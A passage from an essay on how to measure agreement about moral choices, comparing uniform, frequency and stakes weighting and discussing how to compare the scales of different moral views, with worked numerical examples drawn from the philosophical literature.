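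The overall figures are much harder to apply outside the study. The average gap of 0.22 depends on the share of contested dilemmas in the sample, which was shaped first by who chose to post and then by a filter that kept only 7.2% of the posts. Suppose a model's gap is 0.05 on agreed choices and 0.30 on contested ones. With the contested shares from the table above, its average gap would be 0.175 on reported dilemmas, 0.06 on choices that people experience as moral, and 0.05 on all choices. The study can therefore support claims about how the models it tested, which newer ones have since replaced, perform at a given level of human consensus, but not a claim that models match people on some percentage of moral choices in general.

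For some purposes, though, a sample of choices people have doubts about is the right one. Someone who builds a chatbot for moral advice should care most about the choices people want advice on, which Russo and colleagues presume are the unclear ones.

### Clashes and trust

The best argument for frequency weighting is that it predicts how people will get on. If two people drawn at random judge the same *n* occurrences, they can expect to disagree about *n*(1 − *A*) of them, where *A* is the frequency-weighted score. With a score of 0.9995 and 100,000 occurrences a year, they would disagree 50 times a year, or about once a week. A uniformly weighted score could not give this estimate. Most of these disagreements would never lead to an argument, because neither person would mention them.

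The prediction works only if the weights come from situations the two people share. Yudkin and colleagues found that dilemmas about what one person expects of another were more common in close relationships, while dilemmas about following procedures, reporting someone to an authority or breaking a norm in public were more common between people who were not close. The weights for flatmates should therefore differ from those for strangers on a train, and two people who would never have clashed on the train might clash often as flatmates.

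Strangers also rely on each other in ways they rarely notice. A shopkeeper who puts goods on open shelves trusts that almost everyone who comes in thinks theft is wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it lets her expect witnesses to take her side if somebody steals. A measure of this agreement should count all occurrences, including unreflective ones, because she depends above all on customers who never consider stealing. Gert's comparison with backyard basketball also supports this reading of his claim best.

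### Choices that almost never come up

The same feature makes frequency weighting almost insensitive to rare choices. Suppose a woman has to decide once in sixty years whether doctors should take her father off a ventilator. At 100,000 choices a year, this is one in 6 million. If people went from complete agreement about it to an even split, her score would fall by less than one ten-millionth.

Samples of ordinary life tend to miss such choices altogether. Nguyen and colleagues found no topic for medical dilemmas among their 47, which they attributed to the rarity of these dilemmas in daily life. A sample with no cases of a choice sets only an upper limit on how common that choice is. A larger sample would probably include a few cases and give a better estimate of their frequency, but they would still get little weight because they are rare.

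Choices that a whole country faces together count for even less. A government may decide once in a generation whether to bring back conscription, which counts as one situation among the trillions its citizens face in that time. A frequency-weighted score of 0.9995 would still be 0.9995 whether the citizens were unanimous about conscription or evenly split.

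## Weighting situations by what is at stake

A plain count of crimes hides rare, grave events just as frequency weighting does. The University of Cambridge notes in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)* that the United Kingdom had 3,578,000 thefts and 729 homicides in the year to September 2019. Another 500 thefts would have increased thefts by about 0.01%, while another 500 homicides would have increased homicides by 69%, yet the total number of crimes would have risen by 500 in either case. Criminologists have therefore built indexes that multiply the number of crimes of each type by the harm one such crime does.

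Stakes weighting does the same for moral choices. The weight of a situation is

*w* = *f* × *s*

where *f* is how often the situation occurs and *s* is the average stakes of one occurrence. These weights then go into the formula for *A*. The woman with the ventilator decision makes about 6 million other choices over the same sixty years. If each of those has stakes of 1 and the ventilator decision has stakes of a million, that one decision carries a seventh of the total weight. If people went from complete agreement about it to an even split, her score would now fall by 0.07, instead of by less than one ten-millionth.

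The average has to cover ordinary occurrences as well as memorable ones. Some crime indexes weight offences by the sentences courts pass. The Police Foundation (2017), a British think tank, explains that if police and prosecutors pursue mainly the worst frauds, the average sentence overstates the harm of a typical fraud, and multiplying it by the number of all frauds inflates the total. Estimating the stakes of lying from the lies that ended marriages would overstate the harm of a typical lie in the same way.

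### Why frequency stays in the weight

If situations were weighted by stakes alone, the score would depend on the worst catastrophe anyone thought to list. Suppose the list includes a choice about whether to set off, for fun, a bomb that would kill everyone on Earth. Its stakes exceed those of everything else on the list combined, and nearly everybody gives the same verdict, so the score is close to 1. If that choice were replaced with one about whether to torture a child to stop the bomb, and people split evenly, the score would be close to 0.5. Nobody has ever faced either choice, so multiplying stakes by frequency gives both a weight of zero.

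Without frequency, the partition problem would also come back, because each part of a divided situation would keep the full stakes.

For a choice that has never come up but might, *f* is the expected number of occurrences. If a government has a 1 in 1,000 chance of facing some choice in the coming century, and 10 million lives would depend on it, the choice weighs as much as one that is certain to arise with 10,000 lives at stake.

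### When the consequences are uncertain

Probability also affects *s*, because most choices can turn out in several ways. To find the stakes of a choice, one compares the expected values of its options. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one drunk drive in 100,000 kills someone, and a death counts as a loss of 1 million. The expected loss is then 10 per drive, even though nearly all drunk drives kill no one.

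The probabilities should reflect what the person choosing could know, since people judge the choice on that basis. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, discusses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has two risky treatments, one of which would cure the patient completely while the other would kill him, and she can't tell which is which. A third, safe treatment would cure him almost entirely. If a full cure is worth 100, the partial cure 95 and death 0, each risky treatment has an expected value of 50, so 45 is at stake in the choice between the safe treatment and a risky one. Nothing is at stake in the choice between the two risky treatments, because their expected values are equal, even though one would in fact cure the patient and the other would kill him.

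*No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's essay on how good the future could be, defines amounts of value by comparing gambles. By this method, the partial cure is worth 95 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 95% chance of a full cure and a 5% chance of death. The method works for any view that can consistently compare every pair of gambles. Some reasonable views can't, for example because they treat some outcomes as incomparable.

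The gambles also have to compare outcomes from different situations. A researcher might ask, for instance, what risk of a death would be as bad as certainly breaking a promise. If she instead scored the best option in every situation at 100 and the worst at 0, every situation would have stakes of 100, and stakes weighting would give the same result as frequency weighting.

### Best-to-worst stakes and disputed stakes

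A paramedic finds an unconscious man who will die without treatment. She can treat him and phone his wife, treat him and let him decide later whether to phone her, or drive away. One observer values these options at 100, 98 and 0. A second observer cares more about the man's privacy and would let him decide about the call. Both think it would be monstrous to drive away. On the first observer's scale, the *best-to-worst stakes* are 100, but the *disputed stakes*, the difference in value between the options the two observers would choose, are only 2.

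Political philosophers drew a similar distinction when asking how much voting power people should have. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision, and that those stakes must be measured separately for each pair of options. Someone may care a great deal whether A or B wins but hardly at all whether B or C does, so assigning her a medium stake in all three options would be wrong for both contests. If each voter's weight equals what she stands to gain or lose between two options, the side with the larger total gain always wins, but only when the weights are set for that pair.

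Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, look for a single number to measure a voter's stakes when there are three or more options. They compare a voter who values the options at 1, 1 and 0 with one who values them at 1, 0 and 0. The two have equal stakes if stakes are the gap between the best and worst values, but the first has twice as much at stake if stakes are the sum of the values. Neither formula could give the disputed stakes, because both ignore which options the disagreeing parties would choose.

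Best-to-worst stakes also depend on which options the researcher includes. Anyone who cooks dinner for friends could poison them, so if every possible option is included, every dinner party has several lives at stake. A researcher can leave out options that nobody would seriously consider, but has to judge which ones those are. Disputed stakes avoid this problem, since two people who disagree about the menu would both reject poisoning the guests.

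However, disputed stakes can't replace best-to-worst stakes in the formula for *A*, because they are zero wherever everyone agrees. Every agreed situation would drop out, and the score would describe only the disputes. Reporting both kinds of stakes is more informative. If the paramedic's choice is the only contested one in a set with total best-to-worst stakes of 1,000, contested choices carry 10% of the stakes, but the dispute concerns only 0.2%. Most moral value could therefore lie in contested choices even if little depended on how the disputes were resolved.

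### The expected loss if someone else decides

It is also possible to measure disagreement without separate weights, by asking how much would be lost, in one person's view, if another person made the choices. For Ana and Ben, Ana's expected loss is the sum, over all situations, of

*f* × (value of Ana's choice − value of Ben's choice)

with both values on Ana's scale. Situations where they choose alike contribute nothing. A grave situation contributes a lot only if Ben would choose something that Ana considers much worse.

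The part in brackets matches a measure of how wrong an act is. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, starts from the idea that an act is wrong to the degree that its consequences fall short of the best available. If the options are worth 100, 99 and 0, choosing the second is wrong to degree 1 and choosing the third is wrong to degree 100. If Ana always picks what she thinks best, her expected loss is the total wrongness, on her scale, of what Ben would do. Gustafsson then gives a shortfall less weight when it would have been hard to bring oneself to choose the better act, and one could adjust the expected loss in the same way.

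The figures below are invented and cover one year. Both Ana and Ben count a broken promise as a loss of 20, which gives their scales a common unit.

| Situation | Occurrences | Ana's choice | Ben's choice | Ana's loss each time if Ben decides | Ben's loss each time if Ana decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | 1,000 | Keep it | Keep it | 0 | 0 |
| Being asked about an ugly haircut | 200 | Tell the truth | Lie | 1 | 2 |
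| Cooking a meal | 500 | Vegetables | Meat | 10 | 0.1 |

If Ben decided everything, Ana would lose 200 × 1 + 500 × 10 = 5,200. If Ana decided everything, Ben would lose 200 × 2 + 500 × 0.1 = 450. They disagree about the same 700 choices, but the measure is not symmetric because Ana thinks Ben's meals do serious harm, while Ben thinks Ana's are just a bit dull. Part of this asymmetry would remain even if their scales had no common unit. Meals make up 96% of Ana's loss and 11% of Ben's, so if they could settle only one dispute, Ana would choose the meals and Ben would choose the lies.

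One can turn a loss into a percentage by comparing it with the loss from always taking the worse option. For Ana, that maximum loss is 25,200, because it includes 1,000 broken promises. Letting Ben decide therefore preserves 79% of what she thinks is at stake, while letting Ana decide preserves 98% of what Ben thinks is at stake.

This is the right measure for someone who has to let another person make her choices, such as a mother naming a guardian for her child. But it needs more information than a survey of verdicts provides. If Ben thinks cooking meat and cooking vegetables are both permissible, we can't tell from his verdict which he would cook. Ana's loss depends on how often he cooks meat.

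### Decisions that many people share

Stakes weighting can give a national decision about conscription the weight it lacked under frequency weighting, but it must not count the consequences once for every citizen who votes. Flanigan and colleagues use a simplified example based on a housing dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A proposal would allow taller buildings and so more affordable homes. Renters at risk of losing their homes make up 10% of residents, and each gains 100 if the proposal passes. Homeowners make up the other 90%, and each gains 1 if it fails. Most residents vote against it.

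In a referendum in a town of 100 people, passing the proposal would produce total gains of 1,000 and rejecting it would produce total gains of 90. On a view that adds up everyone's gains, the stakes are 910. Assigning all 910 to each of the 100 voters would give a total of 91,000, which is 100 times too much. A researcher can instead treat the referendum as one occurrence with stakes of 910, or as 100 votes with stakes of 9.1 each. Both give a total of 910, because the stakes per occurrence fall by the same factor as the frequency rises.

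Equal shares are harder to justify when people have unequal influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. Any two of the others together hold four of the seven votes, so the single vote never decides the outcome. Dividing the stakes in proportion to votes would give this voter a seventh of them, while dividing them in proportion to power to affect the outcome would give none. In large electorates the two methods usually give similar results.

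Assigning each person the difference that his or her own act makes gives amounts that don't add up to the right total, though that difference is a sensible thing to consider when deciding whether to vote. If the proposal fails by 90 votes to 10, no single vote made a difference, and the sum is zero. When a soldier kills someone on an officer's order, and the death required both the order and the soldier's obedience, each of them made the whole difference, and the sum counts the victim twice.

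Purchases have both features. If a shop orders chickens in boxes of 20, and one sale in every 20 triggers a new order, each sale leads on average to one more chicken. Adding up the effects of all the shoppers' purchases then gives the right number of chickens. But each chicken's death also depended on choices made by the farmer, the slaughterhouse worker and the shop manager, and counting it in full for the shopper and each of them would count it four times. The researcher can assign each death to one of the four people or divide it among them, provided the shares add up to one.

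Measured agreement can depend on whose choice a harm is counted under. For example, people may agree that an officer should never have ordered a soldier to kill someone but disagree about whether the soldier should have obeyed. Counting the death under the officer's choice gives more weight to a situation people agree on, while counting it under the soldier's gives more weight to one they disagree on. A study should state which way it counts such harms and check whether its result holds under the other.

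### Rights, duties and character

Many people think that acts can be wrong for reasons other than their results. For example, a surgeon might be able to save one patient by killing another for his organs. One of them dies whatever the surgeon does, so the outcomes may be equally good. If they are, the stakes are zero, and stakes weighting would ignore the choice between murdering a patient and leaving him alone.

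One reply is to count rights violations as part of an outcome's value. The Forethought essay notes that many non-consequentialist views can assign values to outcomes. But it adds that someone may think an outcome is better and still think it wrong to choose it, in which case the values don't determine the verdict.

A better reply is to weight each situation by how serious the wrong is. Hurka observes that most people consider murder a more serious wrong than stealing a car, and stealing a car more serious than breaking a promise to have lunch. He explains this with W. D. Ross's theory, in which duties have different strengths and can outweigh one another. Weighting by seriousness gives killing the patient a heavy weight even if the outcomes are equal. The expected-loss measure can also use seriousness, by counting how seriously wrong each of Ben's choices would be on Ana's view.

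A drawback of weighting by stakes is that seriousness is hard to measure. Suppose it is permissible to kill an innocent person only if this saves at least twenty others, and a doctor kills one to save nineteen. Her act is as serious as failing to save one life if seriousness depends on the gap between the duty she broke and the duty she fulfilled, but as serious as failing to save twenty if it depends only on the strength of the duty she broke. Hurka favours the gap for duties to do good, since someone who saves six people out of ten has done better than someone who saves none. For duties such as not killing, he leans towards a mixture of the two measures, which gives 10.5 if they count equally, though he also calls it defensible to use the gap for all duties. The weight of this situation can therefore vary twentyfold between views he takes seriously.

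Multiplying by frequency also requires more precise ratios of seriousness than most people can intuit. Hurka thinks intuition can tell us that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise. But if people break 10 million promises for every murder, those broken promises together outweigh the murder when it is a million times as serious as one broken promise, but not when it is a billion times as serious.

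Punishment can be expressed in numbers, and Hurka accepts it as a rough test of seriousness, along with guilt and blame, though a person's motives can affect all three. The Cambridge index takes its weights from the starting prison terms in sentencing guidelines. But minor wrongs such as breaking a lunch date carry no prison term, and where people disagree about whether something should be a crime, the sentence reflects the view that prevailed in law.

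Some views don't allow degrees of seriousness. Kant held that an act violates a strict duty if not everyone could act on its principle without contradiction, and a contradiction either exists or doesn't. Hurka infers that a lying promise to have lunch would then be as serious as murder, which he counts against such views. If all wrongs were equally serious, stakes weighting would be the same as frequency weighting. Weighting by seriousness also gives no weight to choices between permissible options. On a view that allows people to keep both kidneys, refusing to donate one is not wrong, even if a stranger dies as a result. This weighting also misses much of what people mean by character, since two people can make the same choice, one out of kindness and the other for show.

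Another objection, whether the weight is value or seriousness, is that the product *f* × *s* assumes that enough trivial matters can outweigh a grave one, and many people reject this. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, asked Americans to choose between an operating room that would save ten people from fatal appendicitis and one that would treat a larger number of people for a small cyst that hurts about once a month. Of the 77 participants who passed the checks, 94% said that no number of cyst patients would be enough. Across six such comparisons between illnesses, 39% never let numbers outweigh severity, 58% let them for some pairs, and 3% let them for every pair. The sample was small, and “no matter how high the number” was one of the answers on offer, which may have made it more tempting than typing in a huge figure. Someone who rejects the assumption can report agreement on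 grave and minor situations separately instead of combining them into a single score.

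## Whose estimate of the stakes to use

People who disagree about what is right usually also disagree about how much is at stake, as Ana and Ben did about their meals. A researcher has to take a moral position to say how much a dinner matters, but not to count how often people cook dinner.

Suppose people all agree on most of a list of situations, such as keeping promises and not stealing, but split evenly on how farmers may treat animals. On moral view A, 90% of the value at stake on the list lies in the treatment of farmed animals and 10% in the agreed matters. On view B, the figures are 5% and 95%. The contested share of the stakes, *s*, is therefore 90% for A and 5% for B. As agreement is 1 − *s*/2, the score is 0.55 with A's weights and 0.975 with B's, for the same people with the same verdicts. (Real opinion on farming may be less even, judging by Pew's result on eating meat.)

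An obvious response is to combine the two sets of weights. If both views get the same total, the contested share is 47.5%, halfway between 90% and 5%. But suppose the raw figures add up to 1,000 on view A and 100 on view B. Farmed animals then account for 900 + 5 out of 1,100, or 82%. If the totals were the other way round, they would account for 13%. In general, with *T* for a view's total,

pooled share = (*T*A × *s*A + *T*B × *s*B) / (*T*A + *T*B)

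Multiplying all of a view's values by ten changes its total but not its share (*s*A or *s*B). So each view has a definite contested share, but the pooled share depends on how the two views' scales compare.

### Why the scales have no common unit

Philosophers have studied this problem mainly by asking how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out that a theory may only rank options, including gambles. Such rankings can show that one difference in value is three times another, but only within the same theory. Multiplying all the theory's values by a million leaves every ranking unchanged, so we can't tell from people's verdicts whether view A's total is 1,000 or 10.

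The scale used for each view's values can decide which option comes out best. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares a population of four people whose well-being averages 50 with a population of 16 people whose well-being averages 25. On the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, the larger population is better by 200. On the Average View, the smaller one is better by 25. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely, and compares these numbers directly, would choose the larger population. But she could just as well write the Average View's values as 50 million and 25 million, and then she would choose the smaller one.

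One way to connect two scales, which Greaves and Ord call content-based, is to find something both views value equally. Holders of A and B might agree, for instance, on the value of a kept promise. If the agreed matters are worth 100 on both views, A's total is 1,000 and B's is about 105, which again gives a contested share of 82%. But they might instead value a hen's suffering equally, while B's holders think human affairs matter far more than A's holders do. Farmed animals would then be worth 900 on both views, B's total would be 18,000, and the contested share would be 9%. The verdicts are consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from them whether A's holders care more about animals than B's holders do, or less about people.

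Some philosophers think that values lie on a universal scale, so that there is a fact about how the stakes in different moral theories compare. Greaves and Ord note that such a scale would make these comparisons meaningful but wouldn't settle any particular one. A researcher could ask people how much of their income they would give up to prevent various wrongs, but a rich person might offer more than a poor person with the same convictions.

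### Counting deaths or years of life

A researcher could instead weight situations by something nearly everyone cares about, such as the number of deaths or years of life that depend on a choice. This works well when people agree on what is at stake and disagree only about what to do. For example, two doctors who disagree about which patient should get the last ventilator may still agree on how long each patient would live with it.

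A proxy such as deaths or years of life works badly when people disagree about what should count. A count of deaths can't be neutral about abortion, because people disagree about whether the death of a fetus matters in the same way as other deaths. Counting years of life treats every assisted suicide as a loss, though supporters may think the remaining years would have been worse than nothing. For A and B, the choice of proxy almost entirely determines the result. If only human deaths count, the treatment of farmed animals gets hardly any weight. If all deaths count equally, it gets nearly all the weight, since people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). That is more than the number of people who die in a year.

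People may also agree on a proxy without agreeing on what it stands for. Forethought argues that people with different values agree on health, wealth and autonomy largely because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both want to be healthy. Forethought expects them to disagree more once technology lets people pursue pleasure or satisfy their wishes directly, because a life of pure bliss might contain hardly any wishes. Similar conflicts already arise. A sedative may leave a dying patient comfortable but unable to finish the letters she wanted to write, and counting years of life doesn't capture the disagreement over whether she is better off.

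Two moral views may lack a common unit even if both base the value of a life on its length. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a drug that would give each of two people, Annie and Betty, nine more years. On a simple utilitarian view, the value of a life is the number of years lived. On a *prioritarian* view, benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off, and here the value of a life is the square root of the years lived. If Annie is 16, saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale and 5 − 4 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. If she is 64, saving her is still worth 9 on the utilitarian scale but only about 0.5 on the prioritarian scale. Both views imply that saving Annie and Betty is twice as good as saving Annie alone, if they are the same age. But one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units if the researcher matches the scales on 16-year-olds, and nearly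 twice as many if she matches them on 64-year-olds.

### Equal ranges, variances or sums

If there is no common unit, a researcher can create one by applying the same rule to every view. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving all theories the same range, so that the best option has the same value on every theory, as does the worst. For a whole list of situations, the range runs from the value of making the worst choice in every situation to the value of making the best. If the values add up across situations, this range equals the total stakes, so equal ranges mean equal totals and a contested share of 47.5%. The rule has to cover the whole list at once, because applying it to each situation separately would amount to frequency weighting.

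Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli objected that equal ranges are arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise, say, the distance between the best option and the average one. Equal ranges also favour views that sort acts into two classes. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. She gives the other 99% to a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the absolutist view as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. This implies that she shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist view were only 0.000001%.

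MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord want theories in which a person has equal credence to have “equal say” over what she does, so they would give theories the same variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. A theory on which all options are equally good never affects a decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from all being equal. That distance is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

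Variance also depends on how a view's value is spread over the list. Suppose each situation has two options and all combinations of choices count equally. If the agreed matters form a single choice, setting A's and B's variances equal gives a contested share of 49%. If the agreed matters form 100 separate choices with equal stakes, the share falls to 14%. Most combinations then include about as many good choices as bad ones, so B's values vary little and have to be multiplied by about eight to match A's variance.

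| Rule for matching the scales | A's total | B's total | Contested share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | 1,000 | 100 | 82% | 0.59 |
| Agreed matters worth the same | 1,000 | 105 | 82% | 0.59 |
| Farmed animals worth the same | 1,000 | 18,000 | 9% | 0.95 |
| Same range | 1,000 | 1,000 | 47.5% | 0.76 |
| Same variance, one agreed choice | 1,000 | 952 | 49% | 0.76 |
| Same variance, 100 agreed choices | 1,000 | 8,384 | 14% | 0.93 |

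The partition problem also arises for options, since variance changes if someone splits one option into two that don't differ morally, such as flicking a switch left or right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord solve this by giving each option a size, which its parts share, much as narrower situations share the occurrences of a broader one. But someone still has to choose the sizes, and the solution doesn't help with the 100 agreed choices, because those really are different.

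Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, suggests that each theory should distribute the same number of points, *K*, over the options in a decision. An option with value *c* gets

*C* = *c* × *K* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

He compares a world of a trillion people, each with well-being of 100, with a world of a hundred people, each with well-being of 101. If 100 points are divided between the worlds, almost all go to the larger one under the Total View, while under the Average View 50.25 go to the smaller and 49.75 to the larger. This method lets the stakes be much higher under one view than another, which isn't possible when every view has the same range within a decision.

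But the result depends on where a view's scale starts. If someone measures average well-being from 100 instead of from zero, the two worlds have values of 0 and 1, and all the Average View's points go to the smaller one. Leicht expects most theories that assign numbers to have a natural zero or meaningful ratios. That seems reasonable for well-being, but less so for ways of keeping hens. Since the rule applies to one decision at a time, a choice about war can't have more than *K* at stake, and a choice about lunch could have nearly that much. Leicht concedes that his method limits the influence of views on which the stakes are very high.

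A more basic problem with using any of these rules to measure agreement is that the researcher assumes how the stakes compare instead of finding out. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord offer equal variance as a way to reach a decision when theories can't be compared, but say it doesn't describe how the theories actually compare. Likewise, a researcher who gives A and B equal totals hasn't discovered that the same amount is at stake on both. Sepielli argues that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake on a theory, we should represent it that way.

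Fairness matters more when the views belong to the people in a survey. Giving every respondent the same total is like giving every voter one vote. But then the totals should be equal for each person, not for each view. If 10% of respondents hold A and 90% hold B, the contested share is 13.5% with equal totals per person and 47.5% with equal totals per view. Equal totals per view would also make the result depend on how the researcher divides the views. Splitting A into one version that stresses hens and another that stresses pigs would raise the share from 47.5% to 62%, even though no respondent had changed a verdict.

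### Views on which vast value is at stake

Unless each person's stakes add up to the same total, a few people who think an enormous amount is at stake can determine the result. Greaves and Ord studied this problem in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people will exist. They assume that someone who is unsure which view is true should choose the option with the highest expected value, weighting each view's values by her credence in it. They compare the Total View with a *person-affecting* view that, in its simplest form, counts only people who already exist. They put the two views on a common scale by giving any change in an existing person's well-being the same value on both.

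In one of their examples, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent human extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, 10,000 future generations are at stake. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them is worth a tenth of one generation's lifetime well-being, which is a hundred times the cost. After subtracting the cost, the Total View favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. Someone should therefore choose the sacrifice if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view. In another example, humanity can settle 100,000 planets at a cost of 10% of people's quality of life for a century, and the ratio between the two views' stakes is 100 million to one.

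A ratio like that would overwhelm a pooled measure of agreement. Suppose 1,000 people each put 100 units of value on the matters they agree about. Of these people, 999 hold the person-affecting view and each put 1 unit on the choice about settling space. If the last person holds the Total View and puts 100 million units on that choice, it makes up 99.9% of the pooled stakes. If she held the person-affecting view too, it would make up 1%.

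More cautious numbers would reduce the ratio, but Greaves and Ord show that in their examples it has no upper limit. As the possible future population grows, so does the amount at stake on the Total View, while the amount at stake on most rival views stays below some fixed level. With a large enough population, the Total View determines the choice at any nonzero credence. (If someone also has credence in views on which adding a person is good only when the new life is better than some minimum, a blend of these views takes the Total View's place.) But the stakes on the rival views may not always be so small. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when our choices leave a large enough background population unaffected, a range of other views, including the Average View, agree in practice with views that add up value person by person.

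There is a good case for letting such views dominate a decision. It makes sense to insure a house even if the chance of a claim is well under 1%, because the loss would be large. Weighting by stakes already ignores people who think nothing is at stake. Similarly, someone who is 99.9% sure that all options are equally good, and divides the remaining 0.1% between two other views, should choose as if those two were the only possibilities.

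The case against rests on examples where the credence is tiny and the claimed stakes are huge. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger claims to have secret powers and promises any reward you name in return for your wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to deliver, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation, which seems absurd. Greaves and Ord think their realistic examples resemble insurance more than mugging, because an honest inquirer should probably give the Total View at least 1% credence. But they accept that someone could reasonably reject the whole approach because of results like theirs.

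The case against is stronger when the aim is to measure agreement. Insurance protects someone who has to act and may be wrong, but a researcher who wants to describe how far people agree has no such decision to make. A figure that depends almost entirely on one respondent in a thousand doesn't describe the other 999. Survey respondents might also exaggerate if they knew that larger numbers counted for more. Leicht argues that this kind of tactical voting isn't a problem for his method because theories, unlike voters, have no interest in misrepresenting their preferences.

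Giving every view the same range between the best and worst possible futures would prevent this kind of swamping, but it has a consequence that Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call absurd in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). On an *unbounded* view, value keeps growing as more resources go to good uses, while on a *bounded* view it approaches a limit. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. With equal ranges, this discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight in familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been.

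They also show how much the choice of method matters. In their example, a person divides her credence equally between an unbounded view, one that limits both how good and how bad things can get, and one that limits only how good they can get. She can choose a cautious option, with a 90% chance of a pleasant but unspectacular future and a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. Or she can take a gamble, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. If all three views agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best future, the cautious option is much better and the gamble is worse than extinction. If the views instead have equal variance, the cautious option is only slightly better.

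The gamble is much better if one matches the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with no lower limit seem to agree about how bad bad things are, and the two views with an upper limit seem to agree about how good good things are. Linking the scales this way makes the best future worth far more on the unbounded view than on the other two. Moorhouse and MacAskill cautiously conclude that unbounded views should probably count for more. But they mention the counterargument that someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like would want an unbounded view to have most of its influence in universes where people could create even more value than in ours, so it might have very little influence here.

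### When a single figure is enough

Reporting a separate score for each view avoids comparing scales between views. Each score uses only ratios within one view, which don't change when someone rescales that view. Ana's expected loss if Ben decided for her also avoids this comparison, because both of its values are on her scale.

Separate scores also have difficulties. Some people can rank wrongs but can't say how much worse one is than another, and others are unsure which view they hold. A researcher can report frequency-weighted agreement for the former and a range for the latter. She also has to group similar views, since a table with a row for every respondent would be unreadable. Any grouping is partly arbitrary, but splitting a group in two doesn't change the other groups' scores, though it can change an average across views.

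A researcher can defend a single figure when the choice of scale makes little difference. The pooled share is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest shares on the individual views. If the contested share is 30% on one view and 35% on another, every way of matching the scales gives a result between 30% and 35%, and the researcher can report "about a third". For A and B, the range is 5% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use.

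A single figure is also defensible when people already share a scale, as with the two doctors who agree on how long each patient would live. Sometimes a group needs one number to make a decision, for example when a charity's trustees want to know how much of their budget goes to contested causes. They can agree to give each trustee the same total, as long as they present the result as the outcome of a voting rule and not as a measurement of how much is at stake.

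In other cases, a researcher can at most report a table of results by view, preferably with the number of people who hold each view. If one person in ten holds A, the table would list the contested share of the stakes as 90% according to those people and 5% according to everyone else.

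## How the scores come apart, and what a sample can show

On any one moral view, the contested share of the best-to-worst stakes depends on *p*, the share of occurrences that are contested, and *r*, the average stakes of a contested occurrence divided by the average stakes of an agreed one.

Suppose one occurrence in 1,000 is contested and has stakes of 10,000, while each of the other 999 has stakes of 1. The contested occurrence then carries 10,000 of the total value of 10,999, or 91%. In general, if *q* is the contested share of the value,

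*q* / (1 − *q*) = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Both sides are odds of contested to agreed cases. By frequency, the odds in this example are 1 to 999, and weighting by stakes multiplies them by *r*.

| *r* | Contested share of the value when *p* = 0.001 | Stakes-weighted score if contested verdicts split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.750 |
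| 10,000 | 91% | 0.545 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.505 |

Contested choices carry half the value when *r* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 999 here. If they were one in a million, they would need about a million times the stakes of agreed choices to carry half the value. A tenfold change in *r* moves their share by about 40 percentage points near the halfway point, but barely changes it at either end of the table.

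The formula also shows how much views A and B differed on farmed animals. The contested share of the stakes was 90% on A and 5% on B, so the odds were 9 to 1 and 1 to 19. Both views apply to the same occurrences, so *p* is the same and only *r* differs. This means *r* must be 171 times as large on A as on B, however often people make choices about farm animals.

### Three scores for one list

Suppose the two evenly split kinds on the invented list of ten make up one occurrence in 1,000 and have 10,000 times the stakes of the eight agreed kinds. The three scores are then:

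| Weighting | Weight on the two contested kinds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 0.90 |
| Frequency | 0.1% | 0.9995 |
| Stakes | 91% | 0.545 |

The last score is above 0.5, even though 91% of the value lies in contested choices, because agreement on an evenly split choice is still 0.5. The contested choices add 0.455 to the score and the agreed ones 0.091. The score is 9% of the way from the minimum of 0.5 to 1, which matches the agreed choices' share of the value.

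The result also depends on how evenly people split. The stakes-weighted score would be 0.66 if the contested verdicts divided 75 to 25, and 0.39 if they divided equally among three options.

### The gap as a covariance

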